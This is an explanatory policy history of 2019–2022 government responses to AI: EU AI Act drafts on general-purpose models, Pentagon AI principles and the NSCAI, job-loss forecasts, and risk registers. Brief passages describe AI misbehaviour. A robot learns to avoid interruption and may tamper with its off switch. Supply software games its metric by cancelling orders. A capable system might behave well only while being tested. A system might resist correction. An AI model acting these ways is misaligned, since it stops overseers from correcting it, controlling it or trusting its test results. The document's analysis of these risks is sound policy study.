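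On 13 May 2022, the French presidency replaced the Slovenian article with a new text in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). To cover models with no single purpose, the new text told developers to read "intended purpose" as any possible high-risk use. A developer whose model might end up in a hiring tool would have to manage risks, check its data, document the system, inform users and make the system accurate and secure. It would also have to help firms building high-risk products on the model. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

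The French draft was weaker than the institute wanted. The institute had asked for an independent body to assess each general-purpose system before sale, but the draft let developers assess their own. It also left human oversight off its list of requirements. There was a practical case for this, since a developer cannot oversee every customer's use of its system, but human oversight was the requirement most closely related to the problem of control.

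### What the Council left for later

The Czech presidency produced four more drafts between July and November. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the last one on 18 November, 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted it unchanged on 6 December as the Council's negotiating position, or "general approach", so ChatGPT had no effect on the wording.

The main change since May was the timing. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the full set of high-risk requirements could apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had adapted them through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under a law. A committee of member states could block these rules. The Commission had to consult, study the likely effects and adopt the rules within 18 months of the Act entering into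 force. If it was late, developers would have no requirements to meet until it did so.

| Version | Duties of the language model's developer | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No high-risk duties | None needed if it states no high-risk use |
| Slovenia, November 2021 | No duties merely for selling the model | None needed |
| France, May 2022 | Some of the high-risk requirements, directly, and help for the hiring firm | Rule out high-risk uses in good faith, or be a small or medium-sized company |
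| Council, December 2022 | Help for the hiring firm, and high-risk requirements after the Commission adapts them | Rule out all high-risk uses in good faith, or be a small or medium-sized company with no partner or linked companies |

The hiring firm had the full high-risk duties under all four versions, except that the December text exempted it if its tool's output was purely accessory to the hiring decision.

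A developer could rule out high-risk uses simply by telling customers in the instructions not to screen job applicants with the model. Doing so would remove its duty to help the hiring firm, along with its other duties. The exception did not apply if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused", and a developer that learned of misuse had to act against it.

In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI objected to the condition about misuse. It thought its existing restrictions would qualify it for the exception, but a company that carefully studied how people might misuse its model would have reasons to expect misuse and so lose the exception, while a company that did no such study would keep it. OpenAI proposed exempting developers that assess misuse regularly and take reasonable steps against it.

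This was a good point about incentives, although OpenAI's wording would also have made it easier for OpenAI to avoid the requirements. The Council kept the condition word for word. It softened the duty to act from "all necessary measures" to "all necessary and proportionate measures", but also tightened it by dropping France's requirement that misuse show a statistically significant trend before a developer had to respond.

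### Regulating models or uses

OpenAI told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system but could have high-risk uses. The company would not support a customer using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support one using it to suggest text for a job advert that a person would check. Both uses involved the same model, so a rule about the model alone would not distinguish between them. OpenAI also opposed a proposal in the European Parliament's draft report of April 2022 to class systems as high-risk if they wrote text that people could mistake for a human's.

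*OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made OpenAI's lobbying public. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that deliberately chose a high-risk use, according to Perrigo's article as excerpted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). Ten industry associations led by BSA, a software lobby group, asked the EU to exclude general-purpose AI from the Act entirely (BSA, 2022).

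The U.S. government backed the companies' position in October 2022. Its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) warned that applying the risk-management duties to every general-purpose provider would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible. The duties required providers to keep managing risks that depended on where customers used their systems, and a provider may know little about that. The U.S. government wanted the law to take account of how much control each provider had.

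Supporters of duties on developers replied that the firms building products often had even less control. ALLAI, a group that works on responsible AI, argued that small companies might find it impossible to make someone else's model comply, so exempting developers could cut these companies off from the best systems. The Future of Life Institute added that one flaw in a model could spread to hundreds of applications built on it. The *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023), by researchers at the AI Now Institute and elsewhere, argued that controls on individual applications could not effectively reduce risks that came from the model.

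Both sides were right about different risks. A developer cannot know whether an employer will ignore its warnings or whether a recruiter will check the tool's rankings. But before selling a model, it can test for bias, leaks of personal data or an ability to write malicious software, and it is usually the only company that can retrain the model. This favours splitting the duties between developers and the firms that use their models. The American objection is a strong argument against making developers answer for every use, but not against making them test their own models.

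A scheme that regulates only how AI is used, like the British plan of July 2022, is especially poorly suited to advanced AI risk, because the danger from a very capable model would not depend on whether a customer had bought it for recruitment or translation.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, concluded in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that the companies had got what they lobbied for. The drafts support only part of this claim. The companies gained a delay, but they did not get general-purpose AI removed from the text, and OpenAI did not get its amendment. Some of them also disliked the delay. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, complained that the Council had taken the central question out of the legislative process and given it to administrators.

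### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

The Council's December rules on classifying high-risk uses and managing their risks cover harms to health, safety and fundamental rights. They do not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control, and neither do the provisions on general-purpose systems in any of the Council's drafts.

An extreme risk could in principle count as a risk to health and safety, but the detailed provisions made this difficult. When deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission had to consider how many people it could harm and whether the harm was reversible. However, it could add uses only within the eight existing areas, so it could not add a model for being unusually capable. Providers of high-risk systems had to identify the foreseeable risks "most likely to occur", wording that fits unlikely disasters poorly. The duty was also limited to risks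 that design, development or technical information could reasonably reduce, so a company that did not know how to keep a system under control could have argued that the rules did not cover the risk of losing control.

The Council also excluded systems used only for research, as well as research on products before they reached the market or entered use. A company could therefore train and test a dangerous model in its laboratory without the Act applying. NIST's draft framework of the same year did name catastrophic risks, but unlike the proposed Act, it was voluntary.

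The Future of Life Institute probably had the strongest motive to raise the subject, but its May 2022 paper based its case on bias, extremist content, privacy and the burden on small companies. Its comments on NIST's first draft, however, listed catastrophic risks among its main concerns. The institute may have judged that European legislators would respond better to harms the Act already covered. The tactic made sense, and general-purpose AI did get into the text, but it also meant that governments could agree to regulate general-purpose systems without ever discussing whether people might lose control of one.

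OpenAI began its paper to the officials with its mission of ensuring that general AI benefits all of humanity, and wrote that this would need oversight from outside the industry. But its proposals on general-purpose systems were about misuse of the products it was already selling.

The final Act became law in 2024. It puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". These duties have applied since August 2025, but in April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) was still negotiating amendments, including on who supervises systems built on general-purpose models.

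## Defence and intelligence: ethics principles and the National Security Commission

The draft AI Act did not cover military AI, and President Trump's December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI exempted defence and national security. Armed forces and intelligence agencies wrote their own rules instead. The American military's rules were more direct than most civilian rules about switching a system off. They were mainly meant for weapons and software that fail in use, not general AI.

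### How the Pentagon arrived at five principles

In 2018 Google declined, under pressure from its employees, to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify people and objects in drone videos. That July the US Department of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, to propose ethical principles for military AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former executive chairman, chaired the board. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, later suggested that Maven might have turned out differently if the principles had existed three years earlier, AFP (2020) reported. One purpose of the principles, then, was to regain the technology industry's trust. Brendan McCord, a defence official, had also promised that the work would include "long-term and short-term AI safety", according to ExecutiveGov.

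The Defense Innovation Board's study took 15 months and drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments, according to its *AI Principles*. The board met experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Its guests included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It also interviewed a representative of the Future of Life Institute. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinised a draft to see whether it would hinder operations.

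The board published its proposals in October 2019. Mark Esper, the defence secretary, adopted a revised version on 24 February 2020.

| Principle | Board's proposal | Version the department adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and answer for a system's development, deployment, use and outcomes | The same, with "care" added and "outcomes" removed |
| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would harm people | Minimise unintended bias |
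| Traceable | Technical experts understand the system and can audit it | Relevant personnel understand it and can audit it |
| Reliable | Test safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life, within a defined domain of use | Test safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life, within defined uses |
| Governable | Detect and avoid unintended harm; allow human or automated shutdown of a system that shows "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Detect and avoid unintended consequences; be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour |

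The replacement of "robustness" with "effectiveness" matters most for advanced AI, because a system can do its job effectively without being able to cope with conditions its designers did not expect. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, gave no reason for the change.

### What "governable" requires

Shanahan said of the last principle that there has to be a way to "disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. A 2012 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. PBS overstated the directive by reporting that it already required humans to be in control of automated weapons.

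The new principle does not guarantee that somebody can stop every system at every moment. In a footnote to its supporting paper, the Defense Innovation Board considered whether the military should build AI systems that people can disable completely. It noted that the military already uses non-AI weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, so a stricter rule for AI could hold the military back. But it also considered worries about systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands" reasonable, and chose the principle's wording as a compromise.

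That footnote is the closest the board came to discussing the loss of control over AI. The paper does not discuss general AI, and it treats AI systems as tools. It does show some familiarity with alignment research, citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the work on interrupting learning systems that British MPs had called a "kill switch" in 2016.

Interrupting a system can cause problems because the system may learn from it. Suppose a robot earns points for deliveries, and its operator stops it whenever it approaches a busy road. The robot may learn that being stopped costs points and start avoiding the operator instead of the road. Researchers showed that, with some learning methods, a robot can learn as if nobody were going to stop it. This removes one incentive to resist interruption, but it does not show that a system able to plan ahead would not tamper with its off switch.

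A more immediate problem is that AI systems on two sides could react to each other within seconds and escalate a conflict before anyone has time to intervene. The board compared this with stock exchanges, where automatic "circuit breakers" halt trading when prices reach a set limit. It suggested similar limits on how much force a system may use, separation between AI systems used in cyber operations, and several layers of authorisation. It also wanted systems to detect when they are outside the conditions they were built for, and then to stop or ask a person for guidance.

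### Intelligence agencies, NATO and Britain

American intelligence agencies released their own principles on 23 July 2020, according to *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), an announcement from ODNI, the office that oversees them. *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* calls for reliable, secure and accurate systems that adversaries cannot easily influence, and for human judgment, especially when an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights. It has no counterpart to the Pentagon's principle on deactivation, perhaps because officials expected analysts to check the software's output before anyone acted on it.

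NATO's 30 members agreed on six principles in October 2021. One of them, governability, closely follows the Pentagon's and includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. In June 2022 the Pentagon published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which assigned particular offices to put the department's principles into practice, including through testing. The same month, Britain's Defence AI Strategy promised that nuclear weapons would remain under human political control regardless of how the country used AI.

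### The National Security Commission's case for speed

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, recommended much more than a set of principles. Its legal mandate included the "future evolution of AI", according to NSCAI's *Preface*. NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* sums up the mission more narrowly, as maintaining the country's advantage in AI.

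Schmidt chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Other members came from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell computing services to the government. These members understood the technology, but their companies stood to gain from faster adoption.

Several commissioners knew the arguments about AI safety well. Eric Horvitz had raised some of them with the Senate in 2016, Andrew Moore had spoken at the White House workshop on safety and control, and Jason Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The commission was therefore better placed than most official bodies to examine advanced AI risk.

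Its final report, published in March 2021, has 16 chapters and more than 700 pages. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* summarised the message as a choice between adopting AI quickly and risking defeat in the next big war. The argument in NSCAI's *Final Report* runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field.
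2. China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade.
3. People cannot keep up with AI-assisted cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles without AI of their own.
4. Advances in AI build on one another, so whoever moves first gains a large advantage.

The commissioners concluded that the armed forces should be ready to use AI widely by 2025. They wanted to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and recommended export controls on the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department imposed such controls in October 2022.

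The point about speed is strong in missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to respond. The commissioners took the claim that advances build on one another as a reason to get ahead of China. That claim resembles the idea behind an intelligence explosion, which people worried about losing control of AI see as a reason to solve safety problems early.

### Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

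NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* urged the government to state clearly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. In August 2019, two American scholars had proposed an AI-based nuclear command system like Russia's "dead hand", which is designed to retaliate after an attack. Work and Shanahan both said publicly that they personally opposed deploying such a system.

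The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such promises, but thought that making them could still help. They called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but in a true prisoner's dilemma promises alone would be useless, because each side does better by breaking its word whatever the other does. The commission's reasoning instead describes a country that would rather not build a risky automatic system as long as it believes its rivals have none, so a credible promise can reassure everyone. The commissioners recognised that a promise would not sway leaders who trusted machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order.

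The commission supported using AI to detect missile launches and combine warnings from different sensors, partly to weed out false alarms. This leaves a gap in the rule, since a president with minutes to respond to a mistaken AI warning would still be the person authorising the launch. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon went further than the commission had asked by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision or carrying it out. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

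The commissioners were much more permissive about other weapons. Breaking Defense (2019) noted that their interim report of November 2019 defended autonomous weapons without using the phrase "human in the loop". In the final report they opposed a global ban, arguing that a properly designed and tested weapon could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorised its use. A treaty would deny the United States and its allies the benefits of such weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks* explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked the commission for something stricter, with limits on the types of weapon and where armies use them, and people able to supervise the weapons, intervene and switch them off.

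### Whether racing adds to the danger

Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races", according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*. A country that expects its rival to deploy a system soon has a reason to cut its own testing short, and a rival that sees this has the same reason. The Defense Innovation Board had already warned that time pressure on "poorly understood systems" could lead to accidents or unintended fighting.

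The commissioners accepted that unchecked use of AI weapons could escalate a conflict. Their answer had two parts. They argued that American procedures could ensure safe and reliable weapons, and that there was little evidence of equally rigorous procedures among the country's competitors. American restraint would then leave the field to less careful states. They also proposed ways to make competition safer:

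- talks with Russia and China about how AI could destabilise a crisis;
- common standards with allies for developing, testing and using AI weapons;
- research on how to verify future arms control agreements without revealing military secrets;
- features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming a weapon.

The proposal for talks with China was realistic, since Chinese and American experts had been meeting unofficially to discuss the safety of military AI. The confidence in American procedures is harder to accept. In a 2019 assessment for the Defense Innovation Board, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, found that the Pentagon's infrastructure and processes were "not yet equipped" to test rapidly changing AI across the whole department. The commission itself asked for better testing, but it also set a 2025 deadline for widespread use of AI.

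These proposals were also about weapons. A race between companies to build general AI could put the same pressure on safety work without involving weapons, and military talks would do little to relieve it.

### General AI in the commission's report

The commission introduced general AI as a subject for research. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a background chapter by the NSCAI, lists "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" as one of five frontiers of the technology. The other four are teamwork between people and machines, new ways of learning, computing on small devices, and reasoning. The commissioners wrote that existing systems had narrow and deep abilities that differed fundamentally from human ones.

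They also knew how quickly this might change. They cited the research paper on GPT-3 and wrote that few people would have predicted such a system five years earlier. But they went on to describe a future of instant translation and better disaster response. Neither the executive summary nor the short official summaries of the 16 chapters mention general AI, so a busy official could easily have read only those and missed the subject.

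In October 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other research groups that worked on advanced AI risk wrote to the commission, urging it to cover pandemics and other "non-traditional" security threats in its final report. The commissioners called for biosecurity to become a top priority, although after a year of Covid-19 they may already have held that view.

### Safety as reliability

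The commission devoted a chapter, "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems", to trustworthy systems. It argued that if AI systems often failed or behaved unpredictably, commanders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not pay for them. Its recommendations included research on AI security, better testing and a senior official responsible for AI in each agency. The commissioners saw little conflict between safety and rapid adoption because they believed safety made rapid adoption possible.

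This idea of safety comes from the way armed forces buy equipment. An office identifies a need and turns it into requirements, and a contractor builds the system. Testers then check that it meets the requirements (verification) and that it meets the original need in realistic conditions (validation). On this view, a system is safe if it keeps passing in the conditions it was built for. The Defense Innovation Board's model was the navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had travelled more than 162 million miles without a reactor accident. But a reactor does not learn, and engineers can specify quite precisely what it should and should not do.

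Suppose the army buys software to route supply trucks and scores it on the share of open orders that arrive on time. The software learns to raise its score by cancelling difficult orders. It might do this reliably and pass every check against a requirement based on that score. Good validation would catch the problem, because somebody would ask the troops whether they had received their supplies. Military testing and alignment research overlap in looking for gaps between the written goal and the real one. The board listed "mis-specifying a goal or value-function" among the faults to watch for.

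The overlap shrinks as systems become more general and capable. Testing "within defined uses" requires a list of uses, which a general system does not have. Such testing is also reliable only if a system behaves in the field as it did in the test, but a capable enough system might recognise the test and avoid unwanted behaviour until it was over. The principle on deactivation applies to "deployed systems", so it does not clearly cover a dangerous model still in the laboratory.

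The board wrote that thoroughly testing many interacting AI systems, even those of 2019, might be impossible because there are too many situations to try. MITRE found no programme in the defence secretary's office dedicated to early research on how to test AI. Such research would have been useful for checking both ordinary military software and much more capable systems.

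## Official forecasts of automation and job loss, 2013–2022

Job loss was the main large-scale harm from AI that governments tried to quantify before 2023. Officials who wrote about losing control of AI almost never estimated how likely it was or how many people it would affect. Most of the job-loss estimates built on or responded to a paper by two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher who gave evidence to MPs in 2016. They estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation.

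### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, argued that, given enough data, machines could already do almost any task outside three "bottlenecks". These were handling irregular objects in untidy places, creative work, and social skills such as persuasion. An occupation's risk therefore depended on how much of each it required. They estimated it in five steps:

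1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations, covering 138 million workers, from a US Labor Department database.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand: 1 if the best existing equipment could do every task, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose only occupations they felt confident about.
3. For each occupation, they looked up nine scores related to the bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others.
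4. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the 70 labels from the nine scores. They then used it to give all 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
5. They called probabilities above 70 per cent high risk and those below 30 per cent low risk. Adding up the workers gave 47 per cent at high risk, 19 per cent at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk.

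The classifier combines the nine scores into a single number, f, and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−f). An f of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and an f of 2 gives 88 per cent. To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and used it to predict the labels of the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. It scored about 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

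This result means that the researchers' judgments fitted the nine scores consistently, but not that the judgments were right. The classifier could correct an isolated odd label, but if all the researchers were too optimistic about driverless lorries, its estimates would be too optimistic as well.

The 47 per cent amounts to about 65 million workers. The only timeframe Frey and Osborne gave was "perhaps a decade or two", and they wrote that they were not trying to forecast changes in employment. They estimated what machines could do and did not consider whether machines would be cheaper than people or how many new jobs might appear.

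### Why the OECD's first estimate was 9 per cent

The OECD commissioned a second estimate from three economists in Germany. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that machines replace tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. They used a survey in which workers described their own work. For the Americans in the survey, they estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with people's tasks, education and other characteristics. They then used that relationship to predict a probability of automation for each worker in 21 countries. Only 9 per cent of American workers had a predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. The average share across the 21 countries was also 9 per cent, with national figures ranging from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in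 Germany and Austria.

Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, so every clerk in the occupation counts as high risk. But according to a separate American survey that Arntz and colleagues cited, only 24 per cent of these clerks do neither group work nor face-to-face work. The other 76 per cent do something that is hard to automate, so a method that scores individual workers will rate many of them lower. The contrast is larger for shop assistants, whose occupation scored 92 per cent, though only 4 per cent of them do neither kind of task.

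A job can disappear even if a machine cannot do all of its tasks. Osborne told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in June 2016 that word processors could not chat with colleagues or make coffee, but could do enough to get rid of the typing pool. If four clerks each spend a quarter of their week in meetings and the rest on ledgers, and software takes over the ledgers, one clerk could attend all the meetings and the firm could dismiss the other three. Frey and Osborne would have counted all four jobs as high risk, while a task-based method might count none.

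Part of the gap is also statistical, because predictions of this kind usually vary less than the figures used to produce them, so fewer workers end up at either extreme. Many jobs moved from just above the 70 per cent line to below it, which does not mean they are safe from automation.

A third estimate, the OECD's *Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018), used more detailed occupational codes and kept closer to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. Nedelkoska and Quintini built their model on Canadian workers, for whom they had detailed codes, and then applied it to other countries, as Quintini explained in *Digitalization and Automation* (2019). The study put 14 per cent of jobs across 32 countries at high risk, equivalent to more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously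 reported* (2018). The OECD considered jobs with a 50 to 70 per cent probability of automation likely to change significantly. Including these brought the total to almost half of all jobs, so a minister could have cited the same study either to reassure people or to alarm them.

### The White House jobs report

In December 2016 the Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a report by staff from five White House offices. It put the share of jobs threatened by automation at 9 to 47 per cent, citing two studies without choosing between them. For comparison, shrinking or closing businesses eliminated about 6 per cent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more.

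In the report, White House economists grouped Frey and Osborne's results by hourly wage and got 83 per cent for jobs paying less than $20, 31 per cent for those paying $20 to $40, and 4 per cent for those paying more. It is unclear what these percentages measure. The text calls them the share of jobs that would come under pressure from automation, but the label on the chart's axis calls them the median probability of automation. A median probability of 83 per cent would mean that half the group lies above that figure and half below, which does not tell us what share is at high risk.

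The same figures had appeared in the president's economic report that February. The Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) reported them as an "83 percent chance" that robots would take low-wage workers' jobs. This was wrong because Frey and Osborne had estimated only whether machines could do the work, not whether they would take the jobs.

The White House economists made their own estimate for driving jobs, taking account of drivers' other tasks. They thought driverless vehicles threatened 80 to 100 per cent of heavy lorry drivers' jobs but only 30 to 40 per cent of school bus drivers' jobs, because somebody still has to look after the children. In total, they estimated that the technology might eliminate or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million of the 3.7 million driving jobs. They warned that this could take decades and that they had not subtracted any new jobs from the total.

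In a report, the Executive Office of the President recommended more investment in AI, better education and training, and more help for people who lost their jobs. The United States spent 0.1 per cent of its national income on programmes such as retraining and job-search help, against an average of 0.6 per cent in other OECD countries. By the report's calculation, matching Germany's training spending as a share of national income would raise annual US funds from $3 billion to $18 billion. At an assumed cost of $6,000 a person, the extra money would train 2.5 million more people a year. The Executive Office also backed wage insurance, which would replace up to half of the lost pay when somebody had to take a lower-paid job.

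They opposed replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, argued that this would mean giving up on keeping people in work. He expected automation to create good jobs that some workers would lack the skills to get, so he preferred to spend the money on training and job matching.

President Obama left office a month later, so his staff had little time to carry this out. In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, President Trump's Treasury secretary, said that AI taking American jobs was 50 to 100 years away and not something he was watching. He later said he had meant something like R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*, and accepted that robotics was already here. If so, his forecast concerned something closer to general AI than to the software in the White House report.

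### British estimates and the robot tax

Frey and Osborne had also worked with the consultancy Deloitte on an estimate for Britain. Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that technology could automate about 35 per cent of British jobs within 10 to 20 years, "purely from a technology point of view". Jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable as those paying £100,000 or more. But he also said that technology had destroyed about 800,000 British jobs over the previous 15 years while helping to create 3.5 million, which paid £10,000 more on average.

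The Office for National Statistics published a much lower figure in March 2019. It estimated that 7.4 per cent of jobs in England, or about 1.5 million, were at high risk of automation in 2017, down from 8.1 per cent in 2011. Women held about 70 per cent of these high-risk jobs. Statisticians suggested that the share might have fallen because automation had already removed some of the riskiest jobs, such as those at supermarket checkouts.

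In September 2019 the Commons business committee finished an inquiry into automation and concluded that Britain had too few robots. In 2016 Paul Mason of Innovate UK, a government funding agency, had told MPs that the latest annual figures showed 2,400 new robots in Britain and 75,000 in China. The business committee opposed a tax on robots and asked for a tax incentive for firms that invested in them. It also wanted more support for retraining, so it disagreed with the alarming forecasts mainly about how fast automation should go.

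The European Parliament had already considered taxation in its robotics resolution of February 2017. Mady Delvaux's draft suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the information for tax and social security. It also asked member states to seriously consider a basic income. Members removed both ideas. The press reported that they had rejected a robot tax, although the draft had proposed only a possible first step towards one.

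A robot tax could slow automation and pay for retraining, but it is difficult to define what to tax. Robot arms are easy to count, but it is harder to count software such as a spreadsheet that lets one clerk do the work of three. Taxing only the arms would favour offices over factories.

### Jobs after the forecasts

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compared the 14 per cent estimate with employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6 per cent in the riskier half of occupations and 18 per cent in the safer half, and there was no mass unemployment. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth, perhaps because automation also made their firms more productive.

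The estimates were fairly good at predicting which occupations would grow more slowly on average, but less reliable for individual occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest estimated risk, at 50 per cent, but the second-fastest employment growth. The comparison ended before Covid-19 and before language models were in wide use.

Later American figures do not show mass job loss either. Unemployment stayed between 4 and 5 per cent in 2025, about half its level in 2010, the year of Frey and Osborne's employment data. The number of heavy lorry drivers rose from about 1.7 million when the White House economists counted them to more than 2 million by 2024. In 2025, however, Stanford economists found in payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other occupations. Economists disagree about how much of the decline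 AI caused, since higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring also affected technology companies.

None of this refutes the 47 per cent figure, which was an estimate of technical exposure over a period that could last until 2033. A better test of Frey and Osborne's reasoning is the bottlenecks to automation they identified, which they got partly wrong. They thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades, and noted that computers struggled with social interaction even when it was only text. Language and image models made rapid progress in these areas, while driverless lorries, which Frey and Osborne expected in the first wave of automation, remained rare. They did anticipate that programs would learn to write software from large databases of code and eventually outdo human programmers.

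Two official studies appeared in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, an OECD working paper, found that only 18 to 27 per cent of the skills and abilities needed in the highest-risk occupations were highly automatable, and concluded that these jobs would change but not disappear completely. The US government and the European Commission, in a joint study with cases from recruitment and warehouses, noted that earlier computers had mainly affected routine work, but that AI could also affect non-routine work, including that of highly educated people. This was a significant change from the White House's 2016 finding that the risk fell mainly on low-paid workers.

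### Why general AI was missing

Several of these researchers and officials had considered much more capable machines. Frey and Osborne discussed whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technique for scanning a human brain and running it on a computer. They expected its impact on employment to be "vast" if it ever worked, but thought it unlikely within a decade or two and left it out of their estimate. Osborne also told MPs that general-purpose AI was "a very distant prospect".

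In the December report's covering letter, White House officials wrote that AI as broadly capable as people was "unlikely" within 20 years. Two months earlier, the National Science and Technology Council had called it "very unlikely", and neither document explains the difference. In a box headed "The End of Work?", the December report also considers whether AI might replace so much human labour that society would have to distribute income by some means other than wages. The report calls this scenario speculative and gives it no probability or date.

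The forecasters' methods would not have helped them much in predicting the effects of general AI. Frey and Osborne's classifier compared occupations that machines could do with those they could not. General AI could by definition do the cognitive part of every job, and with capable enough robots it could do the physical part too. All 70 occupations used to train the classifier would then be labelled automatable, and the nine scores could no longer separate risky occupations from safe ones. The forecast would be that 100 per cent of jobs were at risk, with no indication of when they would be automated or what would happen to wages.

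The forecasts also treated automation as something employers choose to buy and can stop using. A system that pursued the wrong goal and resisted correction could do enormous harm without replacing any workers. Surveys of people's tasks at work would not detect that risk, and retraining would not reduce it.

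## Risk registers, foresight and planning for extreme risks

Officials commissioned forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, but never similar forecasts about losing control of AI. Their standard way of comparing disasters was the national risk register, in which they score dangers such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. No public British register before 2023 had an entry for AI. In 2021, American intelligence analysts who study possible futures named "runaway AI" as a threat to humanity, but they could not make anyone prepare for it.

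### How a register scores a risk

The British government keeps a confidential National Security Risk Assessment, which had about 130 entries in 2019, and publishes a shorter version as the National Risk Register. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a committee on risk planning, describes the process:

1. Each department looks for dangers in its own policy area.
2. For each danger it writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which falls somewhere between the worst thing that could happen and the most likely one. Independent experts review it.
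3. Officials score the likelihood of the scenario happening in the next two years from 1 to 5. Each extra point means that it is ten times as likely.
4. They score its impact from 1 to 5 in the same way, considering deaths, economic damage, disruption to services, the environment and security.
5. A lead department takes responsibility for preparing.

A risk that scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact is, on average, about as harmful as one that scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact, since the second is 100 times less likely but 100 times worse. But the impact scale stops at 5, so a disaster that ended civilisation could get the same impact score as a very severe pandemic.

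Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that averaging the impact scores for different kinds of harm was not meaningful. Suppose a disease scores 5 for deaths and 1 for environmental damage. The average score is 3, which represents a hundredth of the harm of a 5, whereas averaging the harms themselves would give about half.

The system had a high reputation before Covid-19. In a debate published by the House of Lords (2023), the committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, recalled an official's claim that governments around the world saw the British assessment as a "gold standard". The assessment included a warning that a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people in Britain, but about 211,000 had died by the time of the debate.

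### Why advanced AI did not fit

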